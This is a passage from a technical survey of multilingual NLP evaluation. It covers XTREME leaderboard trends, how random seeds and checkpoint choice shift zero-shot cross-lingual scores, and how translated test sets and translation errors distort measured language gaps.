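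The overall scores match an average over the four task types rather than the ten tasks, so retrieval gets a quarter of the weight. Without retrieval, mT5-XXL would average 73.7 and XLM-R 68.8. Retrieval scores also depend heavily on whether the model is fine-tuned first. On Tatoeba, XLM-R scored 57.3 in XTREME without fine-tuning and 77.3 in XTREME-R after fine-tuning on English question answering, though the XTREME-R version covers a few more languages.

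### Simple questions in 50 languages

XTREME-R came with MultiCheckList, a set of basic question-answering tests in 50 languages. Translators worked on only about 550 words of sentence templates and the words that fill their gaps, because translating a whole test set into that many languages would have cost too much. A program then combined the templates and words into test cases. One English item reads "Ben is smaller than Frank. Who is less small?" The translations cost $4,360 in total, and the program produced 200 cases per language for each of six tests.

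XLM-R, fine-tuned on English questions, had an error rate of 23.7% in English and 52.4% on average across languages. The rate was 100% in Wolof, 99.9% in Yoruba and 83.0% in Swahili. Scarce training data can't be the whole explanation, since the error rate was also 82.2% in Chinese and 85.1% in Thai, languages in which XLM-R labels more than three-quarters of XNLI pairs correctly.

Some of these failures come from the form of the tests. Filled-in templates can read oddly, and one Japanese question literally means "Who is more not calm?" The model also gets no credit for an answer that is too long. When a German item described a camera as violet and tiny and asked for its color, XLM-R answered "violet and tiny". The English average is also misleading, because the model failed 90.4% of the cases about degree, such as who is least happy about a project, but at most 38.5% on any of the other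 five tests. Still, odd phrasing is unlikely to explain a complete failure on all six tests in Wolof, which Ruder and colleagues list among the languages with little or no pretraining data.

XTREME-R also extended ExplainaBoard, which splits test items by properties such as answer length and can show large differences that an average over languages and items hides. On XQuAD, for example, ERNIE-M did best on short answers in almost every language, and in Greek its scores on short and long answers differed by more than 40 points.

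### Why the submissions stopped

The last submission on the XTREME leaderboard is VECO 2.0, from March 17, 2023. Progress had already slowed by then. The leading score was 84.5 in November 2021, 85.0 in May 2022, 85.5 in September 2022 and 85.8 after VECO 2.0. The September leader was Microsoft's T-ULRv6, an encoder with 4.6 billion parameters, pretrained on translations between non-English language pairs such as Swahili and Arabic. Teams were using ever larger models for gains of half a point, though there was still a good deal of room for improvement in tagging and question answering.

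Meanwhile, researchers were turning to large language models, which can do a task from instructions and a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Such models fit badly on a leaderboard for encoders. mT5 scored 89.8 on classification, only a point below the eventual leader, but its listed average is 40.9 because it has no scores for tagging or retrieval.

Prompted models had not made the encoders obsolete on XTREME's own tasks. *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5 and the open model BLOOMZ on 16 datasets in 70 languages. The prompts had English instructions and usually eight solved examples, or four for tasks with long texts. The examples were in the language of the test or in English. GPT-4's average score was lower than that of the encoder T-ULRv6 on XNLI (75.4 against 88.8) and named entities (55.5 against 84.7), but higher on XCOPA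 (89.7 against 82.2).

Part of GPT-4's deficit has nothing to do with transfer, because T-ULRv6 had trained on thousands of labeled examples and so had learned exactly what form an answer should take. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports that on the English part of XQuAD, GPT-4 matched the reference answer exactly on 65.6% of questions, while even mBERT reached 72.2%. But GPT-4 also lost more when the language changed. Its F1 fell by about 16 points, from 83.2 in English to an average of 66.8 in the other ten languages, while T-ULRv6's fell by less than 5.

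Both causes probably contributed. Gains from fine-tuned encoders were shrinking, and the new models raised questions that researchers could not answer with the leaderboard. Neither the 2023 scores nor the comparison with GPT-4 suggests that researchers left because the problem was solved.

Later benchmarks changed different parts of the design. *XTREME-UP* (2023) focuses on under-represented languages, assumes little data exists for them, and chooses tasks that are useful to their speakers. It includes images and audio as well as text. *MEGA* keeps many of XTREME's datasets but replaces fine-tuning with prompts, and adds tests of summarization, toxicity and gender bias. *Cetvel* (2025) covers only Turkish, on the grounds that multilingual benchmarks such as XTREME and XTREME-R typically have only one or two datasets per task.

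Researchers still use XTREME's tasks for smaller models, and ModernELECTRA's average of 62.7 in 2026 leaves those models plenty of room to improve. GPT-4's results are more than three years old, so they are little evidence of how well the largest models do now. Newer results on these tasks would also be hard to interpret, because the datasets have been public for years and may be in the training data. BLOOMZ beat GPT-4 on PAWS-X, XQuAD and TyDiQA-GoldP, but its developers had included all three datasets in its fine-tuning.

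### The languages at the bottom

For the languages that the benchmarks cover well, high averages reflect real improvement. On XQuAD, mBERT scored lowest in Thai, with an F1 of 42.7, while T-ULRv6 reached 87.0 in that language. T-ULRv6's lowest score was 79.2, in Chinese. But every language in XQuAD has a Wikipedia with well over 100,000 articles.

Quechua has about 20,000, and its results are much worse. On XCOPA, where guessing gives 50%, mT5-XXL averaged 74.9% across all 11 languages but scored 54.4% in Quechua. With 500 test items, that score is barely distinguishable from chance, and XLM-R's 52.8% is not distinguishable from it. Ruder and colleagues could not try training on translated data because their translation system did not translate into Quechua.

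Failures like this hardly affect the overall score. In XTREME-R, Wolof is one of 37 languages in one of two structured prediction tasks, and structured prediction is one of four task types, so Wolof contributes 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/37, or about 0.3%, of the total. If a model's tagging score in Wolof fell from 60 to zero, its overall score would drop by 0.2 points. A model can therefore approach human level on the benchmark average while remaining useless in several of the benchmark's languages.

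Prompted models had the same weakness in 2023. When GPT-3.5 received XCOPA items in Quechua or Haitian Creole after examples in English, it often replied that it did not understand the language, but it almost never did so when the examples were in the same language as the item. GPT-4 chose the right ending for 77.6% of short stories in Burmese. That rose to 93.2% when Ahuja and colleagues first machine-translated the stories into English, so most of its errors came from reading Burmese, not from following the story.

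## How far do scores depend on random seeds and checkpoint choice?

Benchmark tables often give one score per model and language, but fine-tuning the same model again can produce a different score. One reason is the random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Developers also save checkpoints, or copies of the model at intervals during training, and must choose which one to test. When a model is fine-tuned on English, the seed and checkpoint usually have little effect on its English score, but they can change its score in another language by several points.

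Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Use English Dev*, compared published results for the pretrained model mBERT on MLDoc, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic. Four papers reported almost the same English accuracy, but their Japanese results differed by almost 17 points.

| | English | French | Japanese | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the four | 93.2 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 70.7 | 66.2 |
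| Highest of the four | 94.2 | 83.0 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 76.9 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 10.4 | 16.7 | 3.0 | 10.7 |

No paper did best across the board. The one with the highest French score had the lowest Chinese score.

Papers can differ in their learning rates and other settings, so Keung and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT ten times, changing only the seed. They trained on 10,000 English MLDoc examples, saved a checkpoint after every 2% of the training data, and kept the one with the highest score on the English development set. The ten chosen checkpoints scored between 96.8% and 97.7% on that set, but between 63.4% and 78.4% on the French test set. On XNLI, the English scores also fell within 0.9 points of each other, while the Thai scores ranged from 51.0% to 55.3%.

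Seeds alone could therefore account for the published disagreement about French. The ten Japanese scores spanned only 7.1 points, less than half the published difference, so the four papers probably differed in other settings too. The English range is a little too narrow, because each checkpoint was the best of its run on that same development set. But the four published English scores were about as close together, so checkpoint selection can't be the main reason English looks so stable.

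A range gets wider as the number of runs grows, so the standard deviation is a better guide to how far to trust one result. For ten normally distributed scores, the range is on average about 3.1 standard deviations, which puts the standard deviation for Thai XNLI at about 1.4 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 × √2, or about 2 points, so two papers using the same method would report Thai scores more than 2 points apart about a third of the time. The 22-point difference between mBERT and XLM-R in Thai is far too large to be noise of this kind, but a new method's two-point gain in a single run could easily be noise.

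### When a better English score means a worse Turkish one

Part of the spread comes from the choice of checkpoint. Within a single MLDoc run, English accuracy rose to a plateau, while Spanish and Japanese accuracy kept swinging by several points. To test whether English scores could be used to pick the better checkpoints, Keung and colleagues drew random pairs of checkpoints whose test accuracy in the target language differed by at least half a point. They then measured directional agreement, which is the share of those pairs in which the checkpoint that did better on the development set also did better on the target-language test, and which would be 50% by chance.

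| Dataset | Target language | Agreement with English development set | Agreement with target-language development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLDoc | Spanish | 59% | 92% |
| MLDoc | Chinese | 50% | 95% |
| MLDoc | Japanese | 42% | 98% |
| XNLI | French | 88% | 87% |
| XNLI | German | 69% | 82% |
| XNLI | Swahili | 44% | 87% |
| XNLI | Turkish | 35% | 85% |

For French on XNLI, English development data worked as well as French data for choosing a checkpoint. For Turkish, the English and Turkish scores agreed on the better of two checkpoints in only 35% of pairs, so a developer would have done better to pick at random, and better still to pick the checkpoint with the lower English score. However, the developer would have needed labeled Turkish data to know this.

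Low agreement does not always mean a large loss of accuracy, however, because the measure ignores the size of accuracy differences beyond the half-point minimum. The ten Turkish scores on XNLI spanned only 1.6 points, the smallest spread of any target language. In Vietnamese, where agreement was 42%, the best score was 71.4% with checkpoints chosen on Vietnamese development data and 71.3% with checkpoints chosen on English. In Thai, choosing checkpoints on Thai development data raised the best score by 2 points.

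### Forgetting and under-specification

Keung and colleagues suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. Fine-tuning on English alone could erase some of what mBERT had learned about other languages. This would explain why Japanese accuracy on MLDoc and Turkish accuracy on XNLI fell as English accuracy rose. It doesn't explain why French and English accuracy usually rose together on XNLI, or why runs with the same data and settings forgot such different amounts.

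*Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization* (Wu, Van Durme and Dredze, 2022) offers another explanation. Many settings of a network's parameters work equally well for a task in English, but only some also work well in, say, Hindi. These settings can't be told apart using English training examples, so the training problem is under-specified, and which solution the model reaches depends on chance.

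To test this, they fine-tuned one model on English alone and another on English and the target language together, starting both from the same parameters. They then mixed the two sets of parameters:

θ(α) = α θ(bilingual) + (1 − α) θ(English-only).

At α = 0 this is the English-only model, at α = 1 it is the bilingual model, and values in between give models on the straight line between them. Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy of these mixtures in both languages for mBERT and XLM-R on four tasks, with English and Arabic as source languages and eight target languages. Source-language accuracy stayed high throughout, while target-language accuracy rose smoothly and almost linearly toward that of the bilingual model. Mixing only the encoders' parameters gave similar results, but mixing only the output layers made hardly any difference. So the English-only encoder, and not just the classifier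 on top of it, is poorly suited to the target language.

A flat English error and a sloping target-language error are enough to make scores vary more across seeds in the target language than in English. A new seed shifts the final parameters by a small δ. To a first approximation, the error in language l then changes by g(l) · δ, where g(l) is the slope of that language's error at the solution. The slope is close to zero in English, so the shift barely changes the English error, but the same shift can raise or lower the error in the target language. Suppose the bilingual model is 10 points better than the English-only model in Hindi and equally good in English. A seed that moves the model a tenth of the way along the line between the two changes its Hindi score by about a point and leaves its English score unchanged.

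Wu and colleagues chose a line that leads to a model trained on the target language, so some rise in target accuracy was inevitable. Source accuracy never drops along the line, which is more informative because it means source-language scores do not steer training toward either end. The experiment does not show whether different seeds scatter models along that line or in some other direction. Target-language error was also flatter for XLM-R than for mBERT, which should make XLM-R less sensitive to the seed.

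The spreads and agreement rates suggest that both explanations are partly right. If fine-tuning steadily erased a language, directional agreement would be low but the runs would have similar final scores, as they did for Turkish on XNLI. If English training left performance in the target language to chance, agreement would be near 50% and final scores would vary widely. French on MLDoc looks like this, with 57% agreement and a spread of 15 points. These are extreme cases from two different datasets, so they are only suggestive. But the explanations are compatible, since a model can drift away from Turkish only if English training doesn't prevent it.

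### Choosing with target-language labels

Keung and colleagues recommended publishing an "oracle" score, which they described as the maximum achievable zero-shot accuracy, alongside the usual zero-shot score. To compute it, developers still train on English but choose the checkpoint using target-language development data. This protects against reporting an arbitrarily bad checkpoint, but it requires labeled data in every language tested.

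An oracle score is zero-shot only in the narrow sense that the model's parameters never change in response to a target-language label. The labels still determine which model gets reported, so a developer who has no Thai labels cannot obtain the Thai oracle score. If the choice is made separately for each language, there may be no single model that reaches all the reported scores. Papers have not always clearly marked this use of labels. XLM-R's developers chose their XNLI checkpoint using the development sets of all the languages together, so the model's well-known scores on that benchmark are not strictly zero-shot.

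Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023), in *Free Lunch*, argued that choosing checkpoints by target-language data violates the zero-shot assumption and overestimates performance. They added that anyone who has target-language labels should train on them. In their experiments with a small number of target-language examples added to the training data, models trained on 100 examples per language and taken at the end of training beat models trained on 50 and selected on target development data, by 78.9 to 77.3 on named entities and 68.2 to 66.2 on question answering. The oracle score is therefore hard to justify as a description of a usable system, but it is still useful for diagnosis. A large difference between the oracle and the ordinary score shows that a poor result came from the choice of checkpoint and not from the encoder.

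### Choosing without them

It takes less work to choose a model using labeled data in one other language, preferably one similar to the target. Chen and Ritter (2020) tested this in *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They fine-tuned 240 mBERT models on English, using 20 seeds for each of 12 combinations of settings. The F1 scores of 60 of these models on Spanish named entities ranged from about 70 to 78.

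They also trained a small network to choose among fine-tuned models. It scores each model using the average vector the model produces for unlabeled text in the target language, usually together with a numerical description of that language. They trained it on pairs of models, using development data in several other languages, to give the higher score to whichever model did better. The table shows how many points each method gained over choosing on English, averaged across languages.

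| Task (number of target languages) | Similar language's labels | Learned selector | 100 target labels | Full target development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging (15) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Question answering (6) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Relations between entities (2) | −0.6 | 3.3 | −0.5 | 3.6 |
| Roles in events (2) | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Named entities (4) | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
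| Named entities, low-resource (8) | 1.4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Choosing a checkpoint by its score on a similar language is unreliable. Using Indonesian labels raised the Maori score from 28.2 to 33.8, but using Russian labels lowered the score in Meadow Mari, a Uralic language of Russia, from 45.3 to 41.1. The learned selector did better on most tasks, and on several it came close to the results of choosing with the full target-language development set. Its large average gain on the low-resource languages depends heavily on Maori, where it reached 43.7. Without Maori, the average gain would be about 3 points.

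The selector doesn't need target labels, but it does need a pool of fine-tuned models, unlabeled target text and labeled data in other languages. Developers could train on that labeled data instead, which is the same objection that applies to the oracle score. Chen and Ritter tried this for tagging, adding labeled data in five languages to the English training set. Among models chosen on English, accuracy in Italian, which was not one of the five, rose from 84.5% to 94.0%. Also using the selector added less than half a point on average.

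Checkpoint averaging needs no development set, not even an English one. Schmidt and colleagues saved a copy of the model after each pass through the training data, then averaged the copies' parameters to produce a single model. They tested this with a smaller version of XLM-R, and the table gives mean scores over five seeds.

| Task | Last checkpoint | Best on English | Best on target | Average of checkpoints |
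|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 61.8 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Question answering | 54.2 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Named entities | 47.1 | 47.4 | 51.0 | 49.3 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.8 | 68.0 |

On NLI, the standard deviation over seeds was at most 0.3 points, well below the 1.4 estimated above for mBERT in Thai, partly because these scores are averages over many languages. Averaging also beat the checkpoints chosen on target data on NLI, so the oracle score is not a true maximum. On named entities, averaging recovered about half of the gain from choosing checkpoints on target data, and on tagging it made no real difference. Choosing on target data didn't reliably make results more consistent, since on named entities it had the largest standard deviation of the four methods, 1.4 points.

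Averaging relies on the early checkpoints already being reasonably good. The question-answering dataset, TyDiQA-GoldP, has a small English training set, and when Schmidt and colleagues halved the amount of training, averaging scored 52.7, below the 54.0 from choosing a checkpoint by its English performance. With larger training sets, averaging seems the best default for anyone who wants a strictly zero-shot score, because it takes almost no extra compute and also made results less sensitive to the learning rate.

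The choice of checkpoint matters more when the model has to write text. Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, fine-tuned the smaller model mT5-base on English summarization and story completion. The model often answered Chinese or Korean input in English. Checkpoints chosen using English data scored 3.2 and 4.9 points lower on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, than checkpoints chosen using the target language. Choosing the checkpoint that gave English sentences and their translations the least similar vectors reduced these gaps to 0.9 and 0.6 points. This method needs translated sentences but no labels for the task. It would work badly for classification, where more similar vectors went with better transfer.

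### Seeds in large language models

Recent results show that scores still vary with the random seed in larger models, even without transfer between languages. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 over five seeds on one English textual entailment task, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 Greek questions. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of changing the data or training method that they had measured with single runs. They estimated that reliably detecting a 3.2-point improvement would take about 40 runs of each version. This number is rough because three runs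 are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. Their estimate was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

The training data was mostly Greek, so a lack of target-language examples can't explain this variance. Formatting errors may explain part of it. The weakest run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. All three runs almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. Changing the seed can therefore change a model's accuracy a good deal while leaving some other aspects of its behavior nearly the same.

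Single runs can also suggest transfer between languages that isn't there. *MGhana-ST* (2026) compares speech translation models each trained on one Ghanaian language with a model trained on several. With one seed, joint training appeared to help in three of four languages, by 2.95 points for Ga. All three gains disappeared with more seeds.

This is a reason for caution about one of the largest recent studies of transfer. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train nine language models on reasoning puzzles in one language at a time, and tested them in up to 14. Transfer was strong, with English training raising scores on the practiced types of puzzle by an average of 25.9 points in English and 17.3 in Swahili. But when they trained Qwen3 models in Swahili or Telugu, scores on unpracticed tasks with English content collapsed in other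 languages while holding up in the training language. A developer who checked only the training language would have missed the collapse, just as one who checks only English development scores can miss losses in Japanese.

Dobler and colleagues used a single seed throughout, so they could not separate the effect of a language from random variation between runs. The Qwen3 result is more credible than most because it recurred across the family's models. A drop on easy mathematics is harder to interpret, because it occurred when they trained one Gemma model to reason in Bengali but not when they trained a smaller one the same way.

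Models that are only prompted avoid the randomness of fine-tuning, but sampling their answers still introduces some. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, sampled five answers per question from four prompted models on XQuAD. The standard deviation between samples averaged 0.4 to 0.8 F1 points, depending on the model. The choice of test questions mattered slightly more, at 0.6 to 1.2 points, and differences between languages were far larger, at 5 to 12 points. For these models, the variation from random sampling is too small to explain much of the difference between languages.

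Prompt wording can also matter. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish tests, uses five wordings for each task. Average scores on its version of Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, differed substantially between wordings, although scores on many other tasks were similar across them. Picking the wording that works best in English could therefore cause much the same problem as picking a checkpoint that way.

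## How much of the gap comes from translating the test?

When a classifier trained on English is tested on XNLI's Thai items, the language changes from English to Thai, and the text changes from sentences that people composed to sentences that translators produced. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than text first written in the same language, and it often keeps traces of the original's wording, features that linguists call translationese. XNLI's English test items are originals, like the training data, so the shift to translated text affects only the other languages. This shift can widen the transfer gap even for a model that handles Thai as well as English. Translation errors can widen it further, because the labels come from the English originals and may not fit a mistranslated item.

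### Shared words that disappear

NLI models tend to predict "entailment" when the two sentences share many words, which is often correct in the English training data. XNLI's translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, so a word that appeared in both could be translated differently in each. In the invented pair "The kids left early" and "The kids left", the English premise contains every word of the hypothesis. A translator might turn the premise into "Los niños se fueron temprano" and the hypothesis into "Los chicos se marcharon". Both translations are correct and the label is still "entailment", but the Spanish sentences share only "los" and "se". A model that relies on shared words may switch to "neutral".

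XLM-R's answers fit this explanation. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) counted how often the model chose each label on the XNLI development set, where each label is correct for a third of the items. After training on the original English data, XLM-R chose "entailment" for 32.4% of the English items but only 27.0% of the items in other languages, where it chose "neutral" too often. Adjusting its output so that each label came up a third of the time in every language raised average accuracy from 81.0% to 82.4%. The adjustment relies on knowing the mix of labels in the test, so it is useful only as a diagnosis.

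Translating the premise and hypothesis together improves translate-test accuracy a good deal. *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* reports that adapting the translation system to NLI text one sentence at a time raised accuracy from 79.9% to 80.8%, while training it to translate each premise and hypothesis as a unit raised it to 83.8%.

### Training on back-translated English

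If the mismatch between original and translated text lowers scores, making the training text look translated should raise them. Artetxe and colleagues tested this with back-translation, machine-translating the English training set into Finnish or Spanish and then back into English while keeping the labels. They also trained XLM-R directly on the Finnish and Spanish versions. The table gives accuracy averaged over five seeds and shows only the Finnish results, as representative of both languages.

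| Test | Trained on original English | Trained on back-translated English | Trained on Finnish translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, translate-test (RoBERTa) | 77.7 | 82.3 | – |
| XNLI, zero-shot (XLM-R) | 81.0 | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| XNLI, English items only (XLM-R) | 90.4 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| Items written in Spanish (XLM-R) | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| The same items in professional English translation (XLM-R) | 77.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

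Training on Finnish translations improved the score in all 14 XNLI languages other than English, even though Finnish is not one of them. Judging by the individual scores, XLM-R's transfer gap fell from 10.0 points to 7.3. At least a quarter of the gap therefore seems to come from the change to translated text. The share could be larger, since machine-translated training data only roughly resembles XNLI's human translations.

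The experiment gives two reasons to reject the explanation in earlier work that such gains come from data augmentation, in which more varied training examples make a model more robust. First, every version of the training set had the same number of examples and of distinct sentences, so no model had more data. Second, a more robust model should also have done better on a 2,490-item test the researchers built, in which Spanish speakers wrote hypotheses for premises from Spanish websites. Models trained on the four translated sets scored between 80.8% and 81.4% on it, while training on the original English gave 81.0%.

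The last row of the table is the most surprising. XLM-R scored 3.5 points lower on English translations of the Spanish items than on the Spanish originals, even though it had trained only on English. Training on back-translated text recovered only 1.3 of those points, so some of the loss may come from translation errors.

The results also change the interpretation of translate-train, which was meant to give the model practice in the target language. XLM-R trained only on Finnish translations averaged 82.4% on the XNLI test set, the same as the published figure for XLM-R trained on translations into all the test languages, so most of the benefit of translate-train on XNLI probably comes from practice with translated text. Similarly, *XNLIeu* (Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2024) reports that translate-train beat zero-shot transfer by less on 621 items written in Basque than on translated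 ones. But that set is small, and its writers were told to avoid the usual shortcuts, so translation was not the only difference.

A higher XNLI score after back-translation doesn't mean that the model reasons better. On a set of English stress tests, back-translation made RoBERTa much less likely to be misled by shared words (accuracy rose from 64.9% to 80.6%) but much worse at recognizing opposites (accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.6%). It is also debatable whether the flaw is in the original or the translated text, because the link between shared words and entailment is an artifact of the English data that translation weakens.

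The effect is smaller on other tasks. The translators of the question-answering sets XQuAD and MLQA saw each question's passage as they worked, and training on back-translated text gave no clear gain in zero-shot transfer on either set. *Synergy with Translation Artifacts for Training and Inference in Multilingual Tasks* (Oh, Ko and Yun, 2022) used Amazon reviews that customers had written in each language. Tested on original reviews, mBERT scored 62.0% after training on original reviews and 60.4% after training on back-translated ones. Tested on reviews machine-translated into English, it scored 56.2% and 56.8%, respectively. Matching the type of training text to the test text helped in both cases, but by less than two points.

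### Labels that no longer fit

XNLI has another copied label that became wrong in translation, like the one on the Chinese "upright" item. The English premise is "That was, that was a pretty scary day", and the hypothesis, "It was a relaxing day", contradicts it. The Urdu translator rendered "pretty scary" as "khoobsoorat", which means "beautiful". A beautiful day may or may not be relaxing, so a model that answers "neutral" is right about the Urdu but is marked wrong.

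The example comes from *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (2024), in which Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi asked native speakers to relabel 200 XNLI items in English, Hindi and Urdu. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), which extends the benchmark to Burmese, describes a similar check. The table shows how often the new labels matched the originals, with the earlier French check for comparison.

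| Audit | Items per language | English | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | 100 | 85% | French 83% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 200 | 90.5% | Hindi 66.5%, Urdu 60% |
| *Myanmar XNLI* | 100 | 71.25% | Burmese 63.25% |

The drops for Hindi and Urdu are far too large to be sampling error, but they don't mean that 40% of the Urdu labels are wrong. Agreement on the English items alone ranges from 71% to 90.5% across the three audits, so agreement depends heavily on who does the labeling. XLM-R also matches the copied labels on 74% of the Urdu items, more often than the native speakers did, which would be hard to explain if 40% of the labels no longer matched the text. However, the model may partly rely on shortcuts such as negative words.

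A comparison with machine translation is more informative. When Agrawal and colleagues translated English items with Google Translate, native speakers' labels matched the original ones for 80% of items in Hindi and 71% in Urdu, well above the figures for XNLI's professional translations. The researchers then trained XLM-R on either original or back-translated English and tested it on both the professional and machine translations. The gaps below are the English score minus each translated score, in points.

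| Training text | Test translated by | Average of 14 languages | Spanish | Urdu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | People | 9.4 | 4.5 | 15.3 | 16.6 |
| Back-translated English | People | 7.5 | 3.3 | 13.6 | 14.5 |
| Original English | Machine | 5.7 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Back-translated English | Machine | 4.5 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 10.3 |

Replacing the human translations halved the Urdu gap but reduced the Spanish gap by only about a point. This suggests that XNLI's Urdu translations are unusually poor. The bottom row may understate the gap, though, because machine translation is more literal and probably keeps more of the shared words. XLM-R probably loses an average of between 4.5 and 7.5 points from the change of language itself.

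Machine translation is not generally better. Heredia and colleagues machine-translated XNLI into Basque and had professionals correct the result. XLM-R scored 75.4% on the uncorrected version and 81.1% on the corrected one.

Several other audits found few changed labels. In *Data and Representation for Turkish Natural Language Inference* (2020), experts checked the translations and judged that only a small percentage of the labels had become inconsistent, mostly because of poor translation. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), bilingual annotators checked 50 translated items in each of four languages, including Hindi, and found invalid labels in 2–4% of them. So the Hindi result for XNLI reflects one set of translations and annotators more than anything about Hindi.

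Even a careful translation can make a label wrong. *KorNLI and KorSTS* (2020) gives an example in which an English premise containing "sir" entails a hypothesis about "the man". The usual Korean word for "sir" also applies to women, so the Korean premise no longer entails that the person is a man.

### Corrected tests for large language models

Newer benchmarks for large language models are often translations too, and similar faults have turned up in them. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals translated from English into ten languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* that models did worse in French than in some languages with far less text online. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French.

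They looked for questions that most strong models failed, retranslated them with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked that models could then solve them. One German question asked how many girls were in the scouts, while the English original asked how many were not. In another question, "5 less" had been translated as "5 times less". They also changed 22 of the English questions, mostly because the wording was ambiguous.

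Part of the French gap came from the scoring script rather than the translation. The script expected English number formats, so it read the French "2.000" as 2 instead of two thousand. It also marked answers in Bengali numerals as wrong. When Peter and colleagues fixed the script and changed nothing else, Gemma 3 27B's Bengali score rose from 45.2% to 86.4%. For GPT-5 in French, fixing the script added 10.0 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4 points, or 21 questions. Its gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2.

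French was the extreme case. Averaging over all ten languages gives the following gaps.

| Model | Original test and script | Better script | Better script and corrected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 9.6 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.6 | 9.3 | 6.8 |

For the strongest model, almost all of the gap was measurement error. The method favors that result, because the researchers selected questions that strong models failed and revised them until models could solve them. They may also have made some sound questions easier, such as ones that models failed because of weak Japanese. Smaller models still had real gaps after all the corrections. GPT OSS 20B, for example, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

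Translation errors do even more damage in tests of AI agents, which have to search the web, read files and return an answer in an exact format. In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) reviewed a machine-translated version of one such test, GAIA, in five languages. In one task, the translation system had turned the answer "CUB", the Olympic code for Cuba, into the Arabic for a lion cub, which no agent could have given as the answer. The reviewers edited 81% to 100% of the 165 tasks in each language, and scores rose by 10.9 to 32.7 points. GPT-5.4's average gap from English fell from 27.8 points to 8.4, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 40.6 to 19.4.

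These figures probably overstate the effect of translation errors alone, because the reviewers also moved some tasks to local settings. For example, they replaced American highways with Korean ones, so those tasks are no longer the same as in English. Kim and colleagues work for LILT, a translation company with an interest in showing that careful translation matters.

Errors are also common in ordinary multiple-choice tests, though each one lowers scores less. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied machine translations of popular English benchmarks into the EU's official languages. In one French item on moral judgment, "wrong" had become "faux" (false). The team used GPT-5.2 to mark errors in a sample of 651 translated questions and compared the answers of eight models. About 63% of the answers were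 to translations with at least one marked error. Models were 6.8 points less likely to be right on these, after allowing for whether they had solved the English version. The overall loss is therefore about 0.63 × 6.8, or 4.3 points.

That estimate is a correlation, and questions that are hard to translate may also be hard for models for other reasons. GPT-5.2's markings agreed only moderately with professional translators' markings. But a loss of a few points is plausible, given how much the MGSM scores changed when the questions did.

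Evidence that unnatural wording alone hurts language models is weaker. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) translated English questions into Chinese and back, and found that three OpenAI models scored 2.2 points lower on average. Without the model whose answers were hardest to parse, the drop was 1.5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found that the Chinese and English questions were completely different in 2 of 228 items sampled from OpenAI's Chinese version of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

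### Which findings hold up

Despite these faults, parallel test sets avoid the uneven difficulty of sets collected separately for each language, such as TyDiQA-GoldP. They also make errors in the test easier to find. If strong models solve a problem in English but nearly all fail it in German, the German version is worth checking.

The main objection is that only the English test uses original text, so any damage from translation affects only the other languages and looks like poor transfer. Artetxe and colleagues suggested writing the items in a language other than English and translating them into all the others, including English. That would put English on the same footing as most of the other languages, although the items would still come from one place. They also suggested writing separate items in every language, which would make the tests no longer comparable, or continuing to translate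 from English but translating whole documents at a time. The last option is the cheapest and would have prevented much of the trouble with XNLI.

Translating a test affects the ranking of models less than the sizes of gaps. XLM-R's 22-point lead over mBERT in Thai is reliable, since both models were tested on the same translations and the lead is much larger than any translation effect measured on XNLI. Thellmann and colleagues predicted how their eight models would score without translation errors and found almost the same order. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compared questions written for each of 31 languages with questions translated from English. A model's score in a single language differed by up to 22 points between the two, but the ranking of models did not change.

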